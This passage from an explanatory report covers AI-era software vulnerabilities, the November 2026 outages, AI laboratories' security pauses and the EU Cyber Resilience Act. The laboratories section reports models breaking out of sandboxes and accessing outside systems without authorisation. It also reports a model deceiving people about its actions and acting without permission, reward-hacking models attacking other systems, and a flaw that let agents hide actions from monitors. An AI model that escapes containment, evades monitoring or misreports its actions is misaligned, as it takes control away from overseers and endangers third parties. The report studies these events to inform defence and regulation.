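With the paper's estimates for Mythos Preview, a defender working on one flaw needs about

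1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks

to release a patch, while an attacker with the same model needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks

to build an exploit. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 = 11.7 weeks. The defender is then faster on average, though the chance of releasing the patch first in any one race is only about even.

Improving both sides equally therefore helped the defender very little. When both moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, the defender's expected losses in the game fell only from 13.79 to 13.22, while attacks became more frequent. One unit of loss is the damage from one attack on a completely unpatched system. Giving the defender Mythos Preview before the attacker had it reduced the losses by 3.48. The best head start was 24 weeks.

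That figure is far less precise than it looks. The researchers got the success probabilities by asking five simulated experts, all running on the language model GPT-5.1, to estimate them from test results. They also had no data on what a week's delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of costs and chose one for which an intermediate head start comes out best. With one vulnerability in the game instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks. The paper makes a good case that the gap between the two sides matters more than the general level of capability, but it can't establish how long Anthropic should wait.

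The model also assumes a single defender who gets the new AI system immediately. Glasswing went to selected partners, and a volunteer who maintains an old version of PHP gains nothing from a head start that only large companies receive. That head start would also end early if attackers obtained an equally capable system elsewhere. The PHP flaws suggest this could happen, since two teams found them with different companies' systems. Early access is still better than releasing a system to everybody at once, if the partners repair what they find and pass the repairs on quickly.

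### Six outages in six days

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, six large American organisations had computer failures. Several officials suspected that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to patch them. The table shows the causes the organisations gave and whether there is public evidence of a hurried security patch. Most of the stated causes come from ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) and an Associated Press article carried by WFTV.

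| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Evidence of a hurried security patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft | Hidden defect in a July update, extra traffic and reduced capacity | None |
| 13 Nov | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Faulty installation while replacing copper lines | None |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None published |
| 16 Nov | United Airlines | None reported | None published |
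| 17 Nov | Apple | An internal update | Purpose of the update unknown |
| 17 Nov | NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | A senior official blamed PHP patches |

Microsoft gave the fullest account. In July it began installing an update on the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its email and office service. The update had a defect that could make a server stop responding under certain traffic. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the company as saying it released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no problem for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer ones.

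About 14 per cent of the gateway servers were also out of service for an unrelated reason, so each of the others carried about 16 per cent more traffic. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft Teams switched to the same gateways in a routine move that added to the load. When servers began to stop, the system sent their users to healthy ones, which failed in the same way. Within two hours the fault had appeared across the whole fleet, according to Infobae's *Un error de julio que nadie detectó causó la caída de Microsoft* (2026). At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped. If all their traffic had moved to the remaining servers, each would have carried more than five times its normal share.

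Email was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations, and gives an outside estimate of about $7 billion in losses. Microsoft could not quickly undo an update that was several months old, so engineers had to take servers offline in batches, correct them and restart them. The company later planned to divide its network into smaller zones to make a failure in one less likely to spread, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

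Staged release can miss a defect that only a rare combination of conditions triggers. Microsoft's defect passed every stage and was on every gateway server by the time those conditions arose.

The FAA's failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, was replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that a technician had continued installing a router despite difficulties, not knowing the fibre line was defective. The new router then flooded older equipment with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). "We had a bad installation," Bedford said. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and the transportation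 secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked for an independent investigation.

### Did hurried patches cause the outages?

Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, saw "good reason to believe" that the outages were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Warner said AI had pressured organisations to fix flaws immediately and sometimes to apply several updates at once. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" when staff patched them after the PHP alert, and that this "is what has happened at the NSA today".

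Clayton's statement is the best evidence for the claim, but it covers only the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could include patching. Anne Neuberger, who used to work there, said she suspected multiple patches. Clayton used broader terms before the House the next day, calling the failures separate outages "associated with maintenance and technical changes". That description fits nearly all the cases, but it doesn't establish that the changes were security patches or that any patches were rushed.

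The evidence goes against the claim in Microsoft's case. The company had installed the update in stages months earlier, and it said the outage was "not related to cyber or AI". It has not said what the July change was for, so the purpose could have been security, but nobody has shown that Microsoft hurried it. The claim has even less support in the FAA's case. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the copper line was due to be discontinued. Berger and Rose (2026) report in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* that Bedford saw no sign of any AI-related issue.

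Apple, JPMorgan and United have published too little to settle the matter. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything". People looked for a common cause after six prominent failures in six days, but large organisations have outages every year, and some will happen close together by chance.

The mechanism Warner described is still plausible. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 changes to its systems in a month, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one such outage is about 10 per cent. If extra patches double the number of changes, and haste doubles the risk of each, the chance rises to about 33 per cent. Companies could test whether this is happening by publishing how many changes they make each month, how many are security patches, and how often each kind causes a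 failure. The November outages are good evidence that the systems are fragile, but without such figures there is very little evidence that security repairs broke them.

### A temporary flood or a lasting advantage?

On the hopeful view, AI is clearing out a stock of old flaws, and the work will shrink once most of them are gone. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, said in November that he saw signs the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Hendrix and Faler. Microsoft's figures fit this so far. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October update, many apparently found with Anthropic's Claude, and more than 1,000 in November. But a one-month fall could easily be chance, and published counts also drop when the people who process reports go on holiday.

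Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, expects things to get worse first. In October he wrote that defenders "need to hold on for ~18 months", which implies that he, too, expects the danger to pass. In November he warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Sundararajan points out that AI companies have a financial interest in such warnings, since they could sell tools to both attackers and defenders. Clinton may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look for independent evidence.

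Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by the Center for AI Safety that he no longer thinks people can "just patch all the bugs", partly because AI may find flaws in hardware. He expects defenders to need a completely different approach. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. If that remains true, attackers would keep an advantage even after the old flaws were fixed, because they could use each new one before the patch reached most users.

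In Faghani's model, whether the problem lasts depends mainly on whether programmers add flaws faster than people can repair them. Researchers could find out by recording when each newly discovered flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. If most discoveries are in old code and their number falls while the search continues at the same intensity, the stock of flaws is shrinking. If a growing share is in code written since 2025, a lasting problem is more likely.

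Software makers can prevent flaws or prove that they are absent. In October Anthropic said that it had used formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour) on more than 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that had survived trillions of test runs. Sundararajan cautions that people still have to check the specification behind each proof, which is hard to automate. Human attention is already scarce. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, ended its rewards for bug reports in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team.

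The hopeful view is much weaker for products that nobody maintains. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, which the manufacturer had stopped patching in March. VulnCheck recorded the first attempt to exploit one of the flaws 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database. Every flaw that AI finds in such a device stays open to attackers until the owner disconnects or replaces the device.

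## The AI laboratories' incidents and pauses of 2026

AI companies were struggling to secure the computers they used to train and test their models, even as those models were finding flaws in other people's software. During 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorization. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work until they had better protection, much as Microsoft had stopped work on Windows in 2002.

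### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Each task runs in an environment with the files and tools the model needs and a program that scores its work. Other pauses affected evaluations, in which the company or outside testers measure what a model can do. Most details in the table come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September dates follow from The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

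| Company | What it stopped | How long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April | A new review of every repaired environment |
| Anthropic | Most new product features | From April to early summer for most teams | Each team met its security criteria |
| OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied, from July | A check of each kind of work under new controls |
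| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in force |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Not stated, but over by 31 August | New security practices for the testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, with some still on hold on 31 August | A tool that blocks escape attempts, and in some cases a manual review |
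| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Repairs after AI agents had attacked the defences |

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI had two reasons to stop in August. In July its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under OpenAI's rules, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working exploits for them without human help. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra could do this.

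During the pause, engineers isolated the programs that run model-written code and disconnected more research computers from the internet. They removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of permanent access rights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra projects stayed on hold after the two weeks because their systems did not yet meet the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

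OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models do. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should stop the activity if they can't. Fortune (2026) called this stop automatic, but in OpenAI's August post, staff carry it out. The whole process could take an hour, not much less than the 78 minutes in which CrowdStrike's faulty file reached millions of computers.

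Monitoring also slows research. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with fixed computing power can then do only 83 per cent as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2), equivalent to losing 61 days a year. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks in August and 11 days in September totalled 25 days. Permanent monitoring may therefore slow the company's research more than both pauses did together, unless it buys more computers.

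To check whether Astra would respect limits, OpenAI also built tests that tempted a model to break into nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 per cent of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The announcement did not give the number of tests. If there were 100, Astra's result would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent under the 3/n rule, and Anthropic notes that testers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times.

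OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities.

### The wider pause in September

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training again, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the pause with a different problem and noted that it was the company's second in three months.

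OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own configuration to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October, but did not disclose this until 23 October. It now considers training its most capable models responsible only if they have no live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

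Some of the repairs also helped outsiders. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could let an attacker run code on affected web systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in February, before anyone knew it was a vulnerability, but they had not released a new version, so users went without the fix for months.

The September pause was useful because it closed routes that a model in training might have found. But the agents' success shows how much the August work had missed. OpenAI was somewhat reassured because its agents had found no route to the internet that a model could trivially exploit while evading the company's monitors.

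METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI systems, disclosed on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They found these weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, so some of the findings may predate the pauses. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

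### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model from those in the training pause. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had become more deceptive about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

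At the start of that month OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best followed its makers' intentions. Within weeks, a successor based on it did worse. Companies therefore have to repeat their safety tests on every version, because a new version can behave worse than the last.

It is unclear how much OpenAI sacrificed by cancelling the model. Sam Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. An assistant that lies about what it has done is both dangerous and a poor product. OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base, so it has not lost all the work. Still, the cancellation shows that the company could reject a nearly finished model while its rivals were releasing theirs.

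### What Anthropic changed before and after July

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, nearly four months before it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems. News reports in September nevertheless described the transfer alongside the company's response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses", the widening gap that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

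If the 150 engineers spent three months on the work, they contributed about 38 person-years, compared with roughly 1,400 in Microsoft's halt. Anthropic is a much smaller company, and the estimate excludes its researchers and existing security staff. Among other changes, the engineers blocked outgoing internet traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the models. Most teams had met their security criteria and returned to their old jobs by early summer.

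A second effort concerned the training tasks. By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than its systems and staff could check them, and a backlog grew, just as unrepaired software flaws pile up. Some environments rewarded cheating, and others set tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. The company froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its checks, and withdrew more than 10 per cent of its environments until their owners had fixed them. Some problems remained because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

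Anthropic later tested how much damage such environments can do by deliberately training a model on 80 faulty ones. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems to get a high score. Neither the original model nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that faulty training tasks can produce dangerous behaviour, but it can't establish that they caused the July incidents. Anthropic does not claim that they were the only cause.

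The company also admitted that its spring security drive had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where its July incidents occurred. In response, it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It told Axios that it had also paused some of its training environments so it could harden its sandboxes and add real-time monitoring (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

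Before resuming the evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access, and to have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision. Testers must tell the model what it may and may not touch. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

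### Who decides when training can resume

In each of these pauses, the company itself decided when it was safe to restart. OpenAI has since proposed a more formal procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Under the proposal, a company would have to document its safeguards before continuing any RL training of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

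*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes how OpenAI's review of a training run would work. After the training team writes its safety case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically.

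The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL training, not the use of finished models. But by 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers.

The dissenting report and the vetoes are improvements, because one worried executive can stop a run even if everyone else wants to continue. But the executives all work for a company that loses money while training is stopped. Steamboat inspectors under the 1838 Act had a similar conflict of interest, since the owners paid them. Outside reviewers with full access would be more independent.

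A restart rule could also include an estimate of how many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a research system and a second, independent team finds 15, five of which the first team also found. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be about 60. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 remain. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Reviewers would still learn more from it than from a statement that the company had repaired everything it found.

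### The calls to slow down

The incidents started an argument about whether the whole industry should slow down. Employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for more coordination on the speed of development. Anthropic said that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders had signed. It distinguished a single company's decisions to put safety before speed from arrangements that stop companies from undercutting one another. It said such arrangements require government and industry to act together in ways that outsiders can verify.

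On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, which does not commit it to training more slowly. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

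Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta's delay shows that a company can slow down on its own, but a general slowdown is meant for companies that would not do so voluntarily.

President Trump rejected the idea, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. His worry about Chinese competition is a serious objection to any agreement that binds only American laboratories. It applies much less to a company pausing for a few weeks to secure its own computers, especially since a rival state could also exploit the weaknesses the company repairs.

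Other critics doubt that much has slowed. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time, and noted that several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI. The company continued smaller training runs, other research and product work during the August pause, and it began releasing Astra 16 days after announcing it. thezvi thought the release cycle had become too fast, since OpenAI had planned a successor to Astra barely a month after Astra.

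OpenAI replied in November that its new requirements do slow its releases. It could support this by publishing each model's originally planned release date and the number of days each safety requirement added. Without this information, outsiders can see that the company stopped some work but not how much this delayed its models.

### Speed or neglected security?

An article published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the failures came from neglecting long-known security practices, and it rejects the choice between racing and slowing down. On this view, speed would be the wrong target. A laboratory that trains models at half the pace but leaves its network open will probably have the same accident later, and it may not need to slow down at all if it closes the network.

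Anthropic's account of its July incidents supports much of this argument. Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, and the company had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence. Its remedies included blocking outgoing traffic by default, checking configurations before use and limiting permanent access. None of these ideas is new. In the 1970s, computer scientists set out the principle that each program should have only the access it needs. OpenAI's September incident also began with a configuration error, after the company had spent weeks securing its systems.

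Still, haste can make people neglect good practice. Anthropic's training tasks were a problem partly because the company was making them faster than it could check them. Anderson had found the same thing in the software industry, where companies knew how to write safer products but earned more by shipping early. Telling a laboratory to follow standard practice may achieve little if its staff don't have time.

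Even good security only limits what a model can reach. Anthropic identified two faults in the models themselves. The models may have explained away evidence that they were attacking real systems, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. A closed network can contain such a model during training, but customers will eventually want to give it access to their email and files. Some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in September were previously unknown, so the company could not have patched them beforehand. Extra layers of defence could still have limited the damage.

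The Lawfare argument is therefore most useful as a guide to what a rule should require. A government could forbid companies to train models above a certain capability until they had closed the network, tested it and set up monitoring. Companies that already met these conditions would lose no time. OpenAI wrote that meeting its own new standards caused "great cost and delays", so such a rule would slow at least some laboratories even if it set no speed limit. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly wrote on X that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

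### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic had once promised more than the pauses it made in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in February, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Under the policy, Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

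The publication Transformer headlined its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Within seven months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both voluntarily paused some work. Anthropic's pauses applied to particular evaluations and training environments, however, not to the development of a whole model, which the old pledge covered. The pauses show that the company was still willing to stop some work, but not whether it would hold back a new model for months.

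The condition about a lead makes sense if the purpose of a pause is to slow the whole field. Call the time the next company needs to match the leader's best model the leader's lead. If the leader pauses and everyone else carries on, then

delay to the field = the shorter of the pause and the lead.

A two-week pause by a company with an eight-week lead delays the most capable AI by two weeks. If the lead is only one week, the same pause causes a one-week delay, and a rival takes first place. A pause by the company in second place causes no delay. This calculation assumes that rivals do not learn from the leader's published work or released models. If they do, a pause by the leader slows them too.

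It makes much less sense for a company to hold back only when it is ahead of its rivals if the danger comes from its own models. A model that escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers does the same harm whether its maker is ahead or behind. In 2026 the companies paused mainly because of the danger from their own models, and a pause can reduce that danger even if no rival joins in.

### Do rivals leave a choice?

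The pauses show that AI companies can choose to slow down despite competition. OpenAI kept its most capable models out of training for 11 days in September, continuing the pause after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on its second day. OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which thezvi judged left Anthropic with a clear edge. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for a month without outside pressure.

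A weaker version of the argument still holds. Every training pause with a known length lasted about a month or less, and each company kept other work going. OpenAI says that its pauses set it back against competitors. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in a briefing announcing the first pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Axios spells his first name Jakob), spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments elsewhere. These companies could tolerate a delay of several weeks, but pausing for a year would be a very different decision.

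An invented example shows how competition affects that decision. Suppose a pause would cost a company $300 million in lost business if its rivals carried on, but only $50 million if they paused too. The pause would remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. On average, it would save the company $100 million (1 per cent of $10 billion), so the company would pause only if its rivals did. Yet the average saving would be $600 million if everyone else's losses were included.

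If an incident convinces the company that the chance of an accident is really 4 per cent, it expects a pause to avoid $400 million of its own losses, so it has reason to pause alone. That may be why OpenAI was willing to stop in August without waiting for anyone else. Companies would also have reason to pause before an incident if they had to pay for the damage they do to others, or if an agreement stopped their rivals at the same time.

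An informal agreement might be enough for a short pause. thezvi suggested that Anthropic answer OpenAI's restraint by releasing no new top model until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic would lose little by this while it was ahead, and each company could see whether the other was complying. However, competitors who agree to delay products may break competition law, which is probably one reason Anthropic asked for a "lawful" way to coordinate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

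A longer slowdown and the capability thresholds that OpenAI proposed on 30 November would both require a way to measure how capable each model is. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time to help establish a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

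Perplexity is easy to compare if every company uses the same text, but it misses much of what went wrong in 2026. RL training can make a model far better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also does not measure whether a model deceives its users, which was one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. OpenAI therefore proposes to combine it with other tests, and wants the first safety check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet said what the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

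## The European Union's rules on releasing products with known flaws

From December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will ban companies from selling a connected product with a vulnerability that they know attackers could use. A second law, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for people harmed by faulty software to claim compensation.

### Which products the Act covers

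The Act covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. It applies to any company that supplies such products commercially in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere or charges nothing. Phone apps, operating systems and connected toys count, as does an online service that the maker built and the product needs in order to work. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of an insurer whose app runs on Amazon's cloud. The insurer must report a serious incident that affects the app, but not one that affects Amazon's infrastructure.

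Medical devices, cars and certified aircraft fall under other EU laws. Products made only for defence are exempt, as is open-source software that its developers do not make money from. The Act's requirements for how makers design and develop a product apply only if they put the product on the EU market. It would therefore not have required the AI laboratories to stop training models they had not released.

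Makers of most products can check compliance themselves. The Act sets stricter checks for "important" products, which include browsers, operating systems, antivirus programs and smart door locks.

### What makers have to do

The Act requires makers to release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", but the software may still have other bugs. A vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Makers must also assess the risks, choose secure default settings and build in techniques that limit the damage from an attack, such as the compiler check that stopped Blaster on Windows Server 2003.

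After the sale, makers must repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and supply free security updates. Where it suits the product, updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Support must last as long as people can be expected to use the product, and at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see when support ends before they pay.

The duty to report attacks has applied since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act in July 2026, but it kept both dates in guidance announced the same day in the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The main duties do not cover a product on the market before December 2027 unless the maker later changes it substantially.

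A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes €600 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million. Small firms cannot be fined for missing the first reporting deadline, and the foundations that support open-source projects cannot be fined at all. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) fixed a drafting error that had kept these exemptions from covering the largest fines.

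### A flaw found a week before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch an electronic door lock in January 2028. A week before the launch, an engineer discovers that the lock still accepts expired guest codes.

The company first has to decide whether an attacker could use the flaw. Sorena's *known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a software vendor's summary of the Commission's answers to common questions, says the company may take existing protections into account. For example, the flaw may be harmless if a server deletes every code when a guest leaves. But if old codes still open the door, the company cannot sell the lock as it is, even with a warning on the box. The AI companies' defence that they had disclosed the risk of prompt injection would not help here.

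The company can still repair the software, switch off guest codes and launch without them, or postpone the launch. It may also let people test an unfinished version of the phone app for a limited time, with a clear notice that the app does not comply. That exception covers only software, so the company could not sell the locks themselves on the same terms.

Locks already in their boxes are a harder problem. The Act's requirements apply to a product as if its owner had installed any necessary security updates. The company could therefore argue that it may ship these locks if a patch is ready on launch day, particularly if the lock does not work until the patch is installed. No court has ruled on this, because the requirement does not apply yet.

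If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, the company must tell that supplier and share any fix it has written. If an outside body has examined the lock's design, the company may need that body to approve the change, which could delay the launch. The company does not have to report the flaw to the authorities, because nobody has used it in an attack.

### When attackers are already using the flaw

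Now suppose that the company missed the flaw, launched the lock, and later learns that burglars are using old codes. It has to do the following:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| No fixed number of hours | Tell affected customers how to protect themselves, and repair the flaw |
| 24 hours after becoming aware | Send the authorities an early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | Describe the flaw, the attack and any protective measures |
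| 14 days after a repair or workaround is available | Send a final report |

According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the early warning is due within 24 hours and the fuller report within 72 hours, both counted from when the company is reasonably certain of the attack after an initial check. The company files both through one website, which passes them to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the same two deadlines for severe incidents, with a final report due a month after the second. A severe incident need not involve an attacker, so an accidental failure like CrowdStrike's might count.

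The law sets exact deadlines for reports but not for repairs, which must be made "without delay" in view of the risk. This is sensible because a rushed patch can cause damage, but it leaves room for argument about how quickly a company must act. A company that cannot make a product comply must withdraw or recall it.

The reporting duty also applies to products sold years ago, and the law firm Lewis Silkin notes that it continues after support ends. A company may therefore have to report attacks on an old lock that it no longer has to patch.

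Reporting also carries a risk, because the authorities will hold details of flaws that nobody has repaired. The leak before October's PHP patch showed how quickly attackers can use such details. The Act lets the authority that first receives a report delay passing it to other countries if there are good security reasons.

There is little evidence yet of how well the duty works. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an English-only website where companies must enter each report by hand. No count of the reports had been found by early December 2026. The Commission has until September 2028 to assess the website. Before then, ENISA could publish the median time between an early warning and a repair, which would show whether makers are repairing flaws faster.

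### Who pays for the damage

The Product Liability Directive deals with compensation, which fines do not provide, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive treats software as a product even when the maker supplies it as an online service. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their loss, but not that the maker was careless.

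Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. That defence no longer applies if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product was under the maker's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a product stays under the maker's control as long as the maker can supply updates. The maker's liability is not reduced if a criminal exploited the flaw, but a court may reduce the compensation if the owner ignored a patch.

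Proving a defect in somebody else's software is hard. Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design* that courts can order a maker to hand over relevant evidence once a customer's claim is plausible. If the maker refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore also help an injured customer win in court.

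The Directive covers personal injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Only individuals can claim, so Delta could not have used it to recover its losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The Directive also does not list missed flights as damage. If an intruder copied someone's files but left them intact, that person would probably have to rely on data protection law.

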